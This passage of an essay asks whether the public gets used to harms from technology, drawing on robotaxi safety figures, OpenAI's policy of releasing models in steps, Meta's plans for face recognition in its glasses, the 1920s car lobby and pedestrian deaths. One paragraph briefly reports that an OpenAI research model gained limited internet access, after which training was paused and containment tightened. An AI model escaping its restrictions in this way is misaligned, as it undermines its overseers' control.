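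Koopman explains in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* why so many miles are necessary. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a robotaxi fleet that was no better would still have about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of driving 300 million miles without one. The fleet would therefore need a clean record of that length to show, with the usual 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. Waymo no longer has a clean record, unless one counts only the crashes it caused. Koopman later estimated that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles. His earlier forecast that this would take decades assumed 50,000 rides a week, which Waymo has long since passed. In the first half of 2026 Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month. At that pace it would reach 2 billion around the end of 2034, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

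Defenders think this is the wrong standard. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* reports reductions of roughly 80% to 90% on a wide range of measures of danger. Deaths and serious injuries mostly come from the same violent collisions, so a fleet with 95% fewer of those collisions could match the human death rate only if the remaining ones were extraordinarily lethal. That seems unlikely for the software Waymo has been running. The argument is less reassuring about future software, because a faulty update can give every car the same new defect at once, and Koopman would restart the count of miles after each major update.

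Korosec's condition was that *overall* deaths fall, and Zipper points out that safer trips might not achieve this if cheap, pleasant robotaxis lead people to travel more. But if deaths per mile fell by 82%, as injury crashes have, robotaxis would have to add more than four and a half new miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before total deaths rose.

The evidence that Waymo reduces injuries is strong, and the evidence on deaths is indirect but favourable. Waymo has sometimes claimed more than this evidence supports. In July 2023, when its cars had driven only a few million miles without a human driver, Waymo's chief safety officer wrote that they were clearly already reducing "traffic injuries and fatalities" in the cities where they operated. The company now concedes that it has too few miles to draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes. In September 2026, Waymo called its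 data "unequivocal" and wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injury. But 841 is its central estimate of the number of injury crashes avoided, and the true number could be lower.

### The deaths people already accept

In the same 2023 post, Waymo's safety officer also argued against normalizing road deaths. The post noted that nearly 43,000 people had died on American roads in 2022 and said there was "absolutely no reason to accept this human carnage as the status quo". The company is therefore asking the public to stop tolerating deaths from human driving and, through Mawakana, to tolerate some deaths from driverless cars. These requests are consistent if driverless cars kill far fewer people than they save.

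People can be so used to an old harm that they reject something safer, which complicates the critics' account. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, thinks this is happening with self-driving cars, partly because most people believe they are better-than-average drivers. If he is right, habituation is favoring human-driven cars over self-driving ones.

Waymo's reply to people who would wait for a better robotaxi draws on a model by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In the model, releasing cars that crash slightly less than people do prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The reasoning is sound if the early cars are safer than human drivers and the maker keeps improving them. Public attitudes matter for the second condition, because a public that had stopped reacting to robotaxi crashes would put less pressure on the company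 to improve its cars.

### OpenAI's case for releasing in steps

Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing AI systems in steps so that developers and society can learn from each release. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists its purposes as understanding safety and misuse, giving "society time to adapt to changes", and getting the benefits of AI to people. OpenAI's *Our principles* says that society needs time to "contend with each successive level of AI capability", understand it and integrate it. It adds that iterative deployment is not the company's only safety strategy.

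OpenAI times its releases partly so that people will adapt, so it is acting to bring about acceptance as well as expecting it. An older OpenAI text, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, shows most clearly what kind of acceptance the company has in mind. There the company hoped that a gradual transition would let people experience the "benefits and downsides" of AI, pass regulation and decide what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". This describes people adapting to AI, and none of these texts contains a forecast that they will stop minding its harms.

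The best defence of the policy is that some flaws appear only in use, and it is better to find them while they do little harm. In a hypothetical example, an AI assistant has a flaw that hurts ten people before anyone understands it. The flaw would cost each of them $1,000 in today's assistant, but $50,000 in the much more powerful assistant of three years from now. If the company releases today's assistant and fixes the flaw, the total harm is $10,000. If it keeps the assistant in the laboratory until the powerful version is ready, the total is $500,000.

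The calculation changes if people get used to the early harm. If the first ten victims don't complain, the newspapers lose interest and the company leaves the flaw in place, the total is $510,000, which is worse than waiting. Complaints, coverage and lawsuits are part of the feedback that makes releasing in steps worthwhile, so a company that believes in iterative deployment should be alarmed if they decline while the harm doesn't. The company can find some flaws by watching how customers use the product, and it has commercial reasons to fix the ones that annoy them. Objections from outside the company matter most when the victim isn't a customer, such as a woman whose neighbour uses an image generator to make a fake nude picture of her.

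Critics say that releasing in steps also weakens objections. Hartzog's normalization cycle and OpenAI's policy describe much the same sequence, in which each product goes a little further than the last and reaches people who are already used to its predecessor. A record of successful launches therefore doesn't show which account is right. Better evidence would be what a company did when a release went badly, especially if it had announced beforehand how much harm from one release would stop the next. AI companies' safety rules have mostly set limits on what a model is able to do, not on the harm that earlier models have caused.

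OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a limited number of its staff access to a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The episode is good evidence that use reveals failures that testing misses. But OpenAI learned this without exposing the public to the model, so the case supports starting small more than it supports releasing widely.

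The defence also assumes that people can recover from each mistake. OpenAI accepts this limit in principle. Its *AI progress and recommendations* says that nobody should release superintelligent AI before they can "robustly align and control" it.

OpenAI's later account of its GPT-2 release shows how a company's view of reasonable caution can change. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator that was weak by today's standards, and released progressively larger versions over nine months. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes what seems to be an earlier wording of the company's safety page, which attributed this decision to an outlook that led to "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety* reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former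 head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. He argued that the GPT-2 release had itself been iterative deployment. He also feared that OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof, so that it would keep releasing systems unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

The current wording is milder, referring to "outsized caution" and presenting it as a source of safety lessons. OpenAI may have become less cautious because GPT-2 did little damage, which would be ordinary learning. Brundage's worry is closer to normalization of deviance, in which an organisation relaxes because no disaster has happened yet. The two wordings alone are not enough to tell which happened.

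### Facebook and Meta

Mark Zuckerberg's remarks of January 2010 are probably the most quoted statement by a technology executive about changing norms. In an on-stage interview at an awards ceremony in San Francisco, the Facebook founder said that people had "really gotten comfortable" sharing more information with more people, and that this social norm had "evolved over time". Many newspaper headlines misreported this as a declaration that privacy was no longer a social norm. He did not use those words, and he presented Facebook as following public attitudes.

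Zuckerberg went on to discuss a change that Facebook had made a month earlier for 350 million users, which made more of their information public. He said the company had asked itself what it would do if it were starting afresh, decided that "these would be the social norms now", and "just went for it". The change could itself create the norm he said he was following. In May 2010 he conceded in the *Washington Post* that the company had "missed the mark" with its complicated privacy controls, and Facebook introduced simpler ones. The FTC later charged that the change had exposed information that users had chosen to keep private, such as lists of friends, without warning them. Facebook settled in 2011 without admitting the charges.

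There is also some evidence on whether he was right about the norm. For their study *Silent Listeners*, Fred Stutzman, Ralph Gross and Alessandro Acquisti followed more than 5,000 Facebook users at Carnegie Mellon University from 2005 to 2011. Until 2009 these users showed less and less to strangers. Then Facebook changed its settings and design, and the amount they disclosed publicly rose again. At this one university, at least, the company's changes seem to have raised disclosure against the trend. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that users had become more accepting of public disclosure, since some may not have noticed the new settings.

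Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice-president, was much blunter about harm in a June 2016 memo to colleagues, which BuzzFeed News published in March 2018. He wrote that connecting people might lead to someone's death by exposing them to bullies, and that someone might die in a terrorist attack "coordinated on our tools". "And still we connect people," he continued. He argued that connecting people justified the company's work on growth, including its "questionable contact importing practices", by which Facebook collected the address books on people's phones.

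When the memo became public, Bosworth said that he did not agree with it and had not agreed with it when he wrote it. He said he had meant to provoke a discussion. Zuckerberg said that he and most people at Facebook had strongly disagreed with it, and that the company had never believed the ends justify the means.

The memo, which critics often cite as proof of cynicism about the public, is evidence about the company's priorities but only weak evidence that it relied on public objections fading. Bosworth, a senior manager, foresaw deaths and could argue for continuing anyway, whether or not he believed the argument. But he did not predict how the public would react. Somebody who thinks growth is worth a few deaths needs only for the company to keep growing, even if the public never gets used to the deaths.

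In February 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Meta was planning to add face recognition to its smart glasses. The feature, called "Name Tag" internally, would let wearers identify people by looking at them. The newspaper quoted an internal document from May 2025 proposing to launch it "during a dynamic political environment", when the civil society groups that Meta expected to attack the product would have their "resources focused on other concerns".

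In the response that the *Times* printed, Meta did not dispute the quotation. It said that it often heard of interest in such a feature, that similar products already existed, and that it was still considering its options and would take a thoughtful approach before releasing anything.

This document proposed timing the launch to weaken the expected objections. If Meta adopted the proposal, that would be both reliance and action. The mechanism would still be distraction, so the case belongs in the row of the table of invented delivery robots where news attention moved elsewhere, because people who do not hear about a product cannot get used to it. The published quotation does not include any hope that the glasses would be too familiar or too widespread to stop by the time the critics were free again, though that is a natural guess about Meta's thinking.

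The *Times* also reported a plan to offer the feature first at a conference for blind people. The company may have wanted to win goodwill by starting with the most sympathetic users. Or it may have wanted people to accept the technology for its real benefits, and so started with those who had the most to gain from it. Either way, the rest of the public, whose faces the glasses would scan, would gain nothing.

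### Companies that held back

Companies sometimes withhold a product that works, which suggests that they don't always expect public objections to fade. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said in 2011 that the company had built a service to identify people from photographs of their faces but decided not to release it because people could use it in very bad ways. Two years later, Google refused to allow face recognition apps on its Glass headset.

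Its restraint did not keep the technology off the market, since Clearview AI and others later built similar tools. A large company may withhold a product to protect its reputation, while a small one with no reputation to lose will release it. If the small company survives the outrage, the large one can enter the market later and point out that such products already exist, as Meta did in its statement about the glasses.

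Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, citing a leap in its ability to hack into computer systems. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, later examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, though it was less clear how much better the model was at finding them. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The delay was only two months, but Anthropic used it to add these safeguards, which it would not have needed if it had just been waiting for people to lose interest.

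OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company reported that such training now runs without live internet access and that it can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI treated the near miss as a warning, which NASA failed to do with the booster seals.

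These cases refute the claim that technology firms release whatever they can and wait for objections to fade. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that firms do this when harms are small and frequent, as with minor losses of privacy, which the public could more plausibly be expected to get used to. Hacking tools and a model that escapes its restrictions could do sudden, large damage, including to the company responsible, and nobody would expect the public to get used to that in time. The OpenAI pause did not concern a product launch. The Google decision is the most relevant of these cases to small, frequent harms.

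### What company papers leave out

Outsiders see internal documents mostly because an employee leaked them or a court ordered their release, and neither process picks documents at random. Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 memos about a product are damning. If an employee leaks 8 of those and 2 of the others, 80% of the memos that readers see will be damning, compared with 1% of all the memos. Lawyers also choose which documents to show a jury, but in court, as in the social media trials of 2026, the other side can add context and question the people who wrote the documents.

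Companies also keep some things out of writing because they know a court may one day read their mail. In a 2024 antitrust ruling against Google, the federal judge Amit Mehta remarked on the lengths to which the company went to avoid creating a paper trail. A manager who counts on the public getting used to a harm has good reasons not to write that down, so the absence of such a memo is only weak evidence that nobody thought it. Public statements are also weak evidence of what executives think, because executives choose them for their effect.

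Even a perfect memo may record one employee's proposal that never reached the person who made the decision, so we also need evidence of what Meta did after the glasses memo. A company's papers can show how it tried to influence public opinion, but not whether it succeeded. Finding that out requires following both the company and the public over many years, as historians can with the American motor lobby of the 1920s.

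## How Americans came to accept road deaths

In 1920 most Americans in cities thought that a driver who hit someone in the street was to blame, whatever the pedestrian had been doing. By 1930 most of them agreed, some grudgingly, that streets were mainly for cars and that people on foot had to keep out of the way. Yearly road deaths more than doubled over the same decade. Peter Norton, a historian at the University of Virginia, reconstructed the change from newspapers, trade journals and the records of motoring organisations. He found that the car industry worked hard to change public opinion because it did not expect public anger to fade by itself.

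### Streets before the motor age

City streets in 1900 were open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct other people. Vendors pushed carts along them, children played in them, and pedestrians crossed wherever they liked. In *The Modern Moloch*, an episode of the radio programme 99% Invisible, Norton compares the streets to a city park today, where visitors rely on a few shared understandings.

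Courts mostly upheld pedestrians' customary right to use the street. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) cites a Chicago judge who ruled in 1913 that the streets belonged to the city, "not to the automobilists", and another Illinois judge who struck down a town's rule requiring pedestrians to use crosswalks. A New York traffic judge said in 1923 that driving was a privilege the state could withdraw. Bruce Cobb, a New York magistrate, held drivers responsible even when a pedestrian darted across a crowded road. The *New York Times* wrote in 1920 that pedestrians had no duty to take all possible care.

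A safety expert observed in 1923 that the average juror made the car owner pay regardless of who had caused the accident. Some of the later change in attitudes therefore corrected a bias against drivers.

People were angry about the rising number of deaths. Cain's *Motor vehicle traffic fatalities and fatality rates* lists 1,599 American road deaths in 1910, 12,155 in 1920 and 17,870 in 1923. Norton estimates that well over 210,000 people died on the roads in the 1920s, while Cain's yearly figures add up to about 200,000. About three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians, and Norton estimated that half of these pedestrians were under 18 (University of Virginia, 2006).

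Cities mourned these children in public, with parades and monuments. In 1923, a St. Louis newspaper printed a cartoon of a driver kneeling before a car and offering it a bowl of children's bodies, as worshippers had once sacrificed children to the god Moloch.

### The Cincinnati vote

Cities had low speed limits, often ten miles an hour or less, but drivers ignored them. So many people wanted cars to have governors, devices that stop an engine from exceeding a set speed. When the magazine *American City* surveyed police chiefs, 318 favoured making governors compulsory and 161 opposed it.

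In Cincinnati, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local law requiring every car to have a governor that cut the engine at 25 miles an hour. The city voted on it in November 1923. Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks* gives the result as 14,012 in favour and 92,427 against.

Opponents of the law raised $7,365.50 from about 2,200 people and companies, while supporters had $1,392.66, all of it from a manufacturer who had hit a four-year-old with his car in 1915. Opponents warned in full-page advertisements that the law would build a wall around the city, because no car could enter without a governor. They also pointed out that a driver could still put the car in neutral and coast downhill at any speed.

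The figures don't fit well with Norton's account of the vote as the industry's narrow escape from a popular movement. Only a third as many people voted for the governors as had signed for them, and Norton told 99% Invisible that he couldn't swear all the signatures were real. The opponents spent about eight cents for each vote on their side, which seems too little to explain a margin of more than six to one. They also included the city's medical academy and its council of trade unions, neither of which was a front for car dealers. Some voters may have wanted safer streets but thought this was a bad law. Still, a large majority refused to limit every car to 25 miles an hour before the industry's national campaign had properly begun.

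The industry was alarmed that the question had reached the ballot at all. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, had warned in 1920 that bad publicity about deaths could lead to "almost unbearable restrictions" on cars. He wanted to persuade people that streets were made for vehicles. Hayes expected objections to grow if left alone, rather than fade as the public got used to the deaths.

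### Motordom's campaign

By the middle of the decade, the car clubs, dealers and manufacturers had begun to call themselves *motordom*. According to Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, they campaigned to change laws, social norms and engineering standards.

Minneapolis and Boston already had rules for pedestrians by 1910 but hardly enforced them, as Norton told Hill (2025) in *Walk*. A 1917 Cincinnati law restricted pedestrians to sidewalks and crosswalks and limited cars to 8 miles an hour downtown. When the police in Kansas City tried to keep people out of the road, some women hit officers with parasols, and the police relaxed enforcement.

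Los Angeles found a way to make such rules work. In 1924 its traffic commission, whose president was Studebaker's top car salesman in the region, hired Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, to draft new ones. His ordinance took effect on 24 January 1925. Streetsblog USA's *Why Americans Don't Walk* (2025) describes it as reversing the balance of power in the city's streets. Downtown, pedestrians had to keep to crosswalks and obey signals. Where there was no signal, they could raise a hand to stop traffic, but the *Los Angeles Times* reported that nobody tried it because nobody believed the cars would stop.

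E. B. Lefferts of the Automobile Club of Southern California organised the publicity. In the week before enforcement began, every radio station in the city broadcast nightly talks about the rules. At first the police mostly blew whistles at offenders instead of arresting them, so that passers-by would turn and laugh. Lefferts thought ridicule worked far better than any other method. Avoiding arrests also kept cases away from judges, who might have ruled that pedestrians still had a right to the road. Within a year a visiting reporter found that pedestrians had learned to obey the signals. Motordom then promoted the ordinance as a model for other cities, with help from the US Department of Commerce.

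The same club proposed a public bond to build tunnels for children walking to school. Voters approved it, and the club chose the first forty sites. The tunnels protected children and let cars go faster on the road above.

To change social norms, motoring interests repurposed an existing insult, "jaywalker". A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and "jaywalker" originally meant someone who got in other people's way on the sidewalk. Motor clubs and safety campaigners applied the word to anyone who crossed the street in the wrong place. In 1921, Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids, Michigan, handed offenders cards telling them they were jaywalking. At a safety parade in New York, a slow-moving Model T repeatedly hit a clown playing a jaywalker.

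Pedestrians tried to answer "jaywalker" with "jay driver", but the term never caught on. Norton explains that a jay is a simpleton, whereas people thought of drivers as tyrants. The American Automobile Association (AAA) paid $25 for the best insult for a reckless motorist, but did little to promote the winner, "flivverboob".

The AAA was much more persistent with children, and by the late 1920s it led the country in classroom safety lessons. Schools taught the rules partly through peer pressure. In 1925 in Detroit, 1,300 pupils watched a twelve-year-old's trial for jaywalking, and a jury of children sentenced him to wash blackboards for a week.

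Newspapers were harder to win over, because most of them routinely blamed drivers. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, set up a news service that gave newspapers blank accident forms, decided from the completed ones who had been at fault, and sent the statistics back for publication. Before the first forms had come in, George Graham, who ran the effort, said that most accidents were the pedestrian's fault. By November 1924 Cobb was complaining that it had become the fashion to blame jaywalkers for 70% to 90% of accidents. Norton searched five large newspapers and found 124 articles using "jaywalker" or a variant of it in 1924, compared with 119 in all the years up to 1922.

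In the early 1920s, the engineers whom business associations hired to reduce congestion judged street users by how efficiently they used space. Private cars did badly by this standard because a streetcar carried far more people in the same length of road. Motordom argued that experts had no business favouring one way of travelling over another, and that drivers were customers whose demand for road space the city should supply. Once engineers accepted this, they sought to relieve congestion by adding more road and to prevent deaths by designing "foolproof" highways that excluded pedestrians. Cities spent the next forty years building such roads.

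Most city families still had no car in 1930. Norton (2008) concludes in *Fighting Traffic* that the car had restored its reputation "less by killing fewer people than by enlisting others" to share the blame.

### How much habituation explains

Nobody counted protests in the 1920s, so there is no way to calculate a reaction rate. But the rate must have fallen, because deaths rose by 75% between 1923 and 1930 while hostility to cars declined. People were still hearing about the deaths, since safety campaigns publicized them constantly.

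Habituation does not explain the timing well. Road deaths multiplied elevenfold between 1910 and 1923, and the public grew angrier throughout. After 1923, anger at drivers subsided even though deaths kept rising, which weakens the argument that the earlier increase was too fast for people to get used to. Cobb noticed the new tone in the newspapers within months of the industry launching its news service, which is much more consistent with a campaign than with slow familiarity.

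Americans in 1930 still deplored road deaths, but many now blamed the pedestrian or the reckless driver. The earlier example of the delivery robots left out this possibility, since its residents either complained about the injuries or did not. A survey on whether road deaths were acceptable would have missed this shift in blame. Hardly anyone proposed to prevent them by restricting cars, so for a manufacturer's purposes the deaths had become normal.

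Habituation probably helped in two smaller ways. The *New York Times* called "jaywalker" a "truly shocking name" in 1915, but Norton thinks that frequent use made the word less insulting, until even people who crossed mid-block accepted that they were jaywalking. Children who learned the rules at school also had a different sense of what was normal from their parents, because they could not remember a time when they could use the whole street.

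The risk of being killed also forced many pedestrians to give way to fast cars long before anyone had persuaded them that they should. Teaching a child to look both ways is a sensible adaptation, but the people taking such precautions were often not the ones enjoying the cars. Some people never accepted this arrangement. Transit Jam's *American Love Affair With the Automobile Is Flawed Cliche, Says Prof* (2020) describes Norton's later research on pedestrian protests, which included mothers blocking roads with baby carriages.

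Norton's evidence is much stronger on what motordom did than on how much difference it made. He shows that attitudes changed after the campaigns and that people at the time noticed the connection, but he does not compare cities that had strong campaigns with similar cities that had weak ones. Meanwhile, Cain's figures imply that the number of registered motor vehicles rose from about 9 million in 1920 to nearly 27 million in 1930. New car owners had reasons to see the street differently even without the campaigns.

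### The case for popular demand

Several historians treat this demand as the main explanation. John Rae, whom Norton calls the dean of American car historians, wrote of a "love affair with the motor vehicle". Scott Bottles, who studied Los Angeles, concluded that the public decided to make room for cars because it preferred them to streetcars. Lefferts admitted that pedestrian control was not very hard to sell to a "motor-minded" population.

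Other writers think that people both wanted cars and feared them. Blanke's *Hell on Wheels* (2007) describes a society torn between exhilaration at its new mobility and anxiety about public safety. Ladd's *Autophobia* describes people accepting the deaths, along with pollution and congestion, in exchange for personal mobility. On that reading, much of the acceptance was adaptation, because people learned how much they valued the car and decided it was worth the harm.

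Norton's supporters reply that the idea of a love affair itself came from advertising. Grist traces the phrase "America's love affair with cars" to a 1957 Chevrolet advertisement. A 1961 television programme hosted by Groucho Marx spread the idea further, and its sponsor, DuPont, had a large stake in General Motors. This history is a good reason to distrust the phrase, but demand for cars predates it, since Ford had sold 15.5 million Model Ts by 1927.

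Cincinnati's voters overwhelmingly rejected a proposal to limit what cars could do, so Planetizen (2024) goes too far when it says of Americans' dependence on cars, "We didn't vote for it".

But people could want a car without wanting cars to have priority over everyone else in the street. A family could buy a Model T for Sunday trips to the country and still want its children to be able to play outside the house. National sales figures cannot show how many people thought this way, and they leave out families without cars. Demand explains why motordom had so many allies by 1930, but not why the blame for a dead child moved from the driver to the child. Norton's account is much stronger on that question.

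### Safer miles, many deaths

The best argument that Americans were right to accept the car is that driving became far safer. The table gives Cain's figures up to 1995 and an estimate for 2025 from *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), published by NHTSA, the federal road safety agency.

| Year | Deaths | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths per 100,000 people |
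|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 17,870 | 85 | 21.02 | 16.0 |
| 1930 | 31,204 | 206 | 15.12 | 25.4 |
| 1937 | 37,819 | 270 | 14.00 | 29.4 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 1,261 | 4.41 | 26.5 |
| 1995 | 41,770 | 2,428 | 1.72 | 15.9 |
| 2025 | 36,640 | 3,331 | 1.10 | 10.7 |

In the first half of 2026 the rate fell to 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. That is 95% lower than in 1923. At the 1923 rate, the driving that Americans did in those six months would have killed about 345,000 people. The actual number was 16,750. (The National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* put it at 18,460, partly because the council also counts deaths off the public roads.)

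Even so, 16,750 deaths in six months is about 93 a day, and more than in the whole of 1922. Deaths per mile fell by 95%, but Americans now drive about 39 times as many miles as they did in 1923. The rate per mile is the right figure for someone deciding whether a trip is safe, but it is less useful for a country deciding how much driving to build its cities around, because using it counts every extra mile as a benefit, including those people drive only because the shops are too far to walk to.

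Deaths per person are a fairer measure of the burden on the public, and they show a smaller improvement. An American's yearly risk of dying on the roads was about a third lower in 2025 than in 1923. If protest had fallen only in proportion to that risk, it would be about two-thirds as strong today as it was when cities held parades for dead children, but it is far weaker.

Most of the improvement also came too late to explain why Americans accepted the car. Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from 25.54 in 1920 to 15.12 in 1930, so a defender of the industry can say that people were responding to real progress. But each person's risk of dying on the road more than doubled over that decade because Americans drove so much more, and pedestrians gained nothing from the extra driving.

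The death rate per mile driven hardly moved from 1927 to 1935, while motordom was winning the argument. That could be because shifting the blame took the pressure off manufacturers, but the Depression, which kept old cars on the road, may be a better explanation. The rate then fell by almost two-thirds between 1937 and 1961, when few Americans questioned the car's place in the city. A harm can therefore keep shrinking after the public has accepted it. Motordom deserves some of the credit, because it promoted highways without crossings or pedestrians, which are safer per mile than ordinary streets. The acceptance wasn't permanent, as the 1966 federal safety law and the later campaign against drunk driving showed.

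The victims have also changed. Pedestrians made up about three-quarters of road deaths in American cities in the 1920s, but about 11% of road deaths nationwide in 2002, when 4,808 were killed. Most people who die on the roads now were travelling in or on a motor vehicle, so more of the risk falls on people who get something in return. This is a serious argument for the bargain that Ladd describes.

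Pedestrian deaths fell partly because people stopped using the street. Even a dangerous road has no deaths of children at play if no children play there, so a fall in pedestrian deaths can mean that drivers have become less dangerous or that walkers have stayed away. Pedestrian deaths have risen again since 2009, even though Americans had learned to keep out of the road long before then.

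## The growth of cars and trucks and the rise in pedestrian deaths

Pedestrian deaths on American roads fell from 7,516 in 1975 to 4,109 in 2009. By 2023 they had risen 78%, to more than 7,300, while other road deaths had risen by only about 13%, according to Brian Potter's 2025 essay *Why Are So Many Pedestrians Killed by Cars in the US?* NHTSA's *Pedestrian Safety* gives a count of 7,080 for 2024, still 72% more than in 2009.

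Vehicles grew during the same years. Over 30 years, the average American passenger vehicle became about 10 inches longer, 8 inches taller, 4 inches wider and 1,000 pounds heavier, according to National Law Review's *Study*. Individual models grew, and buyers also moved from cars to SUVs and pickups. GAO's *Pedestrian and Cyclist Safety* (2026), an audit by the investigative agency of the US Congress, reports that the average pickup was 3.3 feet longer in 2022 than in 1992. SUVs' share of the market rose from 30% in 2008 to 48% in 2018.

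Zuboff's and Hartzog's cycles both begin with a company doing something new that people object to. Cars and trucks, however, grew gradually from one model year to the next, so the public never had an obvious moment to protest.

### What a tall front does

A low car usually hits a pedestrian's legs, and the person rolls onto the hood, which can absorb some of the impact. A tall vehicle hits the torso or head and knocks the person onto the road, sometimes under the wheels.

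In *Relevant vehicle front-end components for pedestrian laboratory testing*, Mueller and Jermakian (2026) studied crashes in Michigan from 2015 to 2024. They compared the height of each hood's front edge with the estimated height of the victim's hips and waist. When the hood was high, head and torso injuries commonly came from the grille, the headlights and the hood's edge. With lower vehicles, head injuries came mainly from the hood and windshield. They did not estimate how many additional deaths the tallest vehicles cause.

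*The association between passenger-vehicle front-end profiles and pedestrian injury severity* (Hu, Monfort and Cicchino, 2024), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used photographs to measure the fronts of 2,958 combinations of model and year and matched them with 17,897 police-reported crashes in seven states. Vehicles with hoods over 40 inches high were about 45% more likely to kill a pedestrian they hit than vehicles with sloping fronts and hoods of 30 inches or less. A sloping front did not reduce the risk among the taller vehicles, but a blunt front raised it by about 26% among medium-height vehicles. Streetsblog USA's *Mega Car Crisis* (2023) quotes Hu as saying there was "no functional benefit to these massive, blocky fronts".

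*The Effect of Front-end Vehicle Height on Pedestrian Death Risk* (Tyndall, 2024) covers fewer crashes in more detail. Justin Tyndall, an economist at the University of Hawaii, used 3,375 crashes from 2016 to 2021 for which the police had estimated the vehicle's speed. He took the vehicles' dimensions from Canadian government data because the American government publishes nothing that he could easily match to crash records. After he allowed for speed, light, alcohol and the victim's age and sex, each extra 10 cm of front height raised the risk of death by 22%. For children the increase was 81%, though that figure comes from only 411 crashes. He dropped about three-quarters of the crashes he started with because information was missing, and those that remained were somewhat deadlier than average.

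Tyndall then calculated what a legal height limit of 1.25 metres would achieve. He measured height at the base of the driver's window, so the limit is not comparable with the 40 inches above. Vehicles over the limit killed about 2,126 pedestrians in 2021. Lowering them to the limit, by 12 cm on average, would have prevented about 24% of those deaths, or 509. The estimate falls to 293 if people would drive the lowered vehicles faster. They might, because cars in his data were travelling at an average of 23.5 miles per hour when they hit someone, compared with 21.1 for SUVs, pickups and vans.

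In June 2026 Michael Keller and colleagues at the *New York Times* estimated that 200 to 400 fewer people a year would have died if vehicles had stayed roughly the same size for the past 25 years, or about a tenth of the recent increase in deaths, according to the Colorado Department of Transportation's summary, *The deadly rise of giant trucks and SUVs*. They found that each extra inch of hood height raised the odds of death by 2.8%. This is about 11% per 10 cm, half of Tyndall's figure.

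beSpacific's *New Study Shows That Tall Hoods Cause Hundreds of Deaths Per Year* describes how they tested the total. Lowering every hood in the data by 3 inches would have saved 3,077 lives from 2016 to 2024. Giving the vehicles hood heights drawn at random from 2002 would have saved 2,624.

The estimates of lives saved answer different questions, so they are easy to misquote.

| Imagined change | Pedestrian deaths avoided per year |
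|---|---|
| Vehicles stay at their size of about 25 years ago (Keller and colleagues) | 200 to 400 |
| No vehicle front is higher than 1.25 metres (Tyndall) | 293 to 509 |
| Cars replace every SUV, pickup and van (Tyndall) | 749 to 1,179 |

All of these estimates may be too low, because they cover only what happens after a vehicle hits someone. A larger vehicle may also hit more people because its driver cannot see them. According to ETSC's *Two new studies underline road safety risk of ever-larger cars* (2026), the *Times* used 3D scans to show that the blind zones of the Chevrolet Silverado, a popular pickup, had almost doubled in two decades. Federal crash records also leave out crashes in driveways and car parks, where drivers may be especially likely not to see a small child.

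### A real cause of a small part of the rise

How much a danger contributes to an *increase* in deaths depends on how much the danger has grown. Suppose every hood in the country had risen by 3 inches. At 2.8% an inch, a pedestrian's odds of dying when hit would have risen by about 9%, or by about 16% with Tyndall's larger figure, while actual pedestrian deaths rose by 72%.

Much of the danger from tall vehicles existed before pedestrian deaths began to rise. ETSC reports that 39% of vehicles on American roads are now tall enough to knock a man of average height to the pavement, but 29% already were in 2002. The SUV boom started in the 1990s, and pedestrian deaths fell for more than a decade while vehicles grew, so something else must have changed or stopped improving around 2009.

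Crashes with ordinary cars also killed more pedestrians and cyclists. GAO's figures show that these deaths rose by 45% between 2010 and 2019, compared with 70% for crashes with SUVs. Cars grew a little too, but not nearly enough to explain the 45% rise.

Darkness and speed probably matter more than size. Three in four pedestrians killed in 2021 died between sunset and sunrise, according to The New York Times' *Why Are So Many American Pedestrians Dying at Night?* (2023). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated from 202 crashes that a pedestrian had a 1% chance of dying when hit at 20 miles per hour, 19% at 35 and more than 80% at 50 (*Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians*, 2024). A lower hood would therefore save few people on a fast road. *Study: Yes, SUVs Are Deadlier Than Sedans* describes research in Tennessee that reached this conclusion and found that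 larger vehicles were not responsible for the increase in pedestrian deaths there.

But these causes cannot be fully separated. A pedestrian killed at night by a speeding pickup might have survived in daylight, at a lower speed, or if hit by a car instead. The institute estimated that at 27 miles per hour, a median-height car had a 30% chance of seriously injuring a pedestrian and a median-height pickup had a 62% chance. Tyndall told Streetsblog USA that vehicle size explained "a fairly small portion" of the rise, and that bad roads and drunk driving become more dangerous as vehicles get larger.

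### Why few people protested

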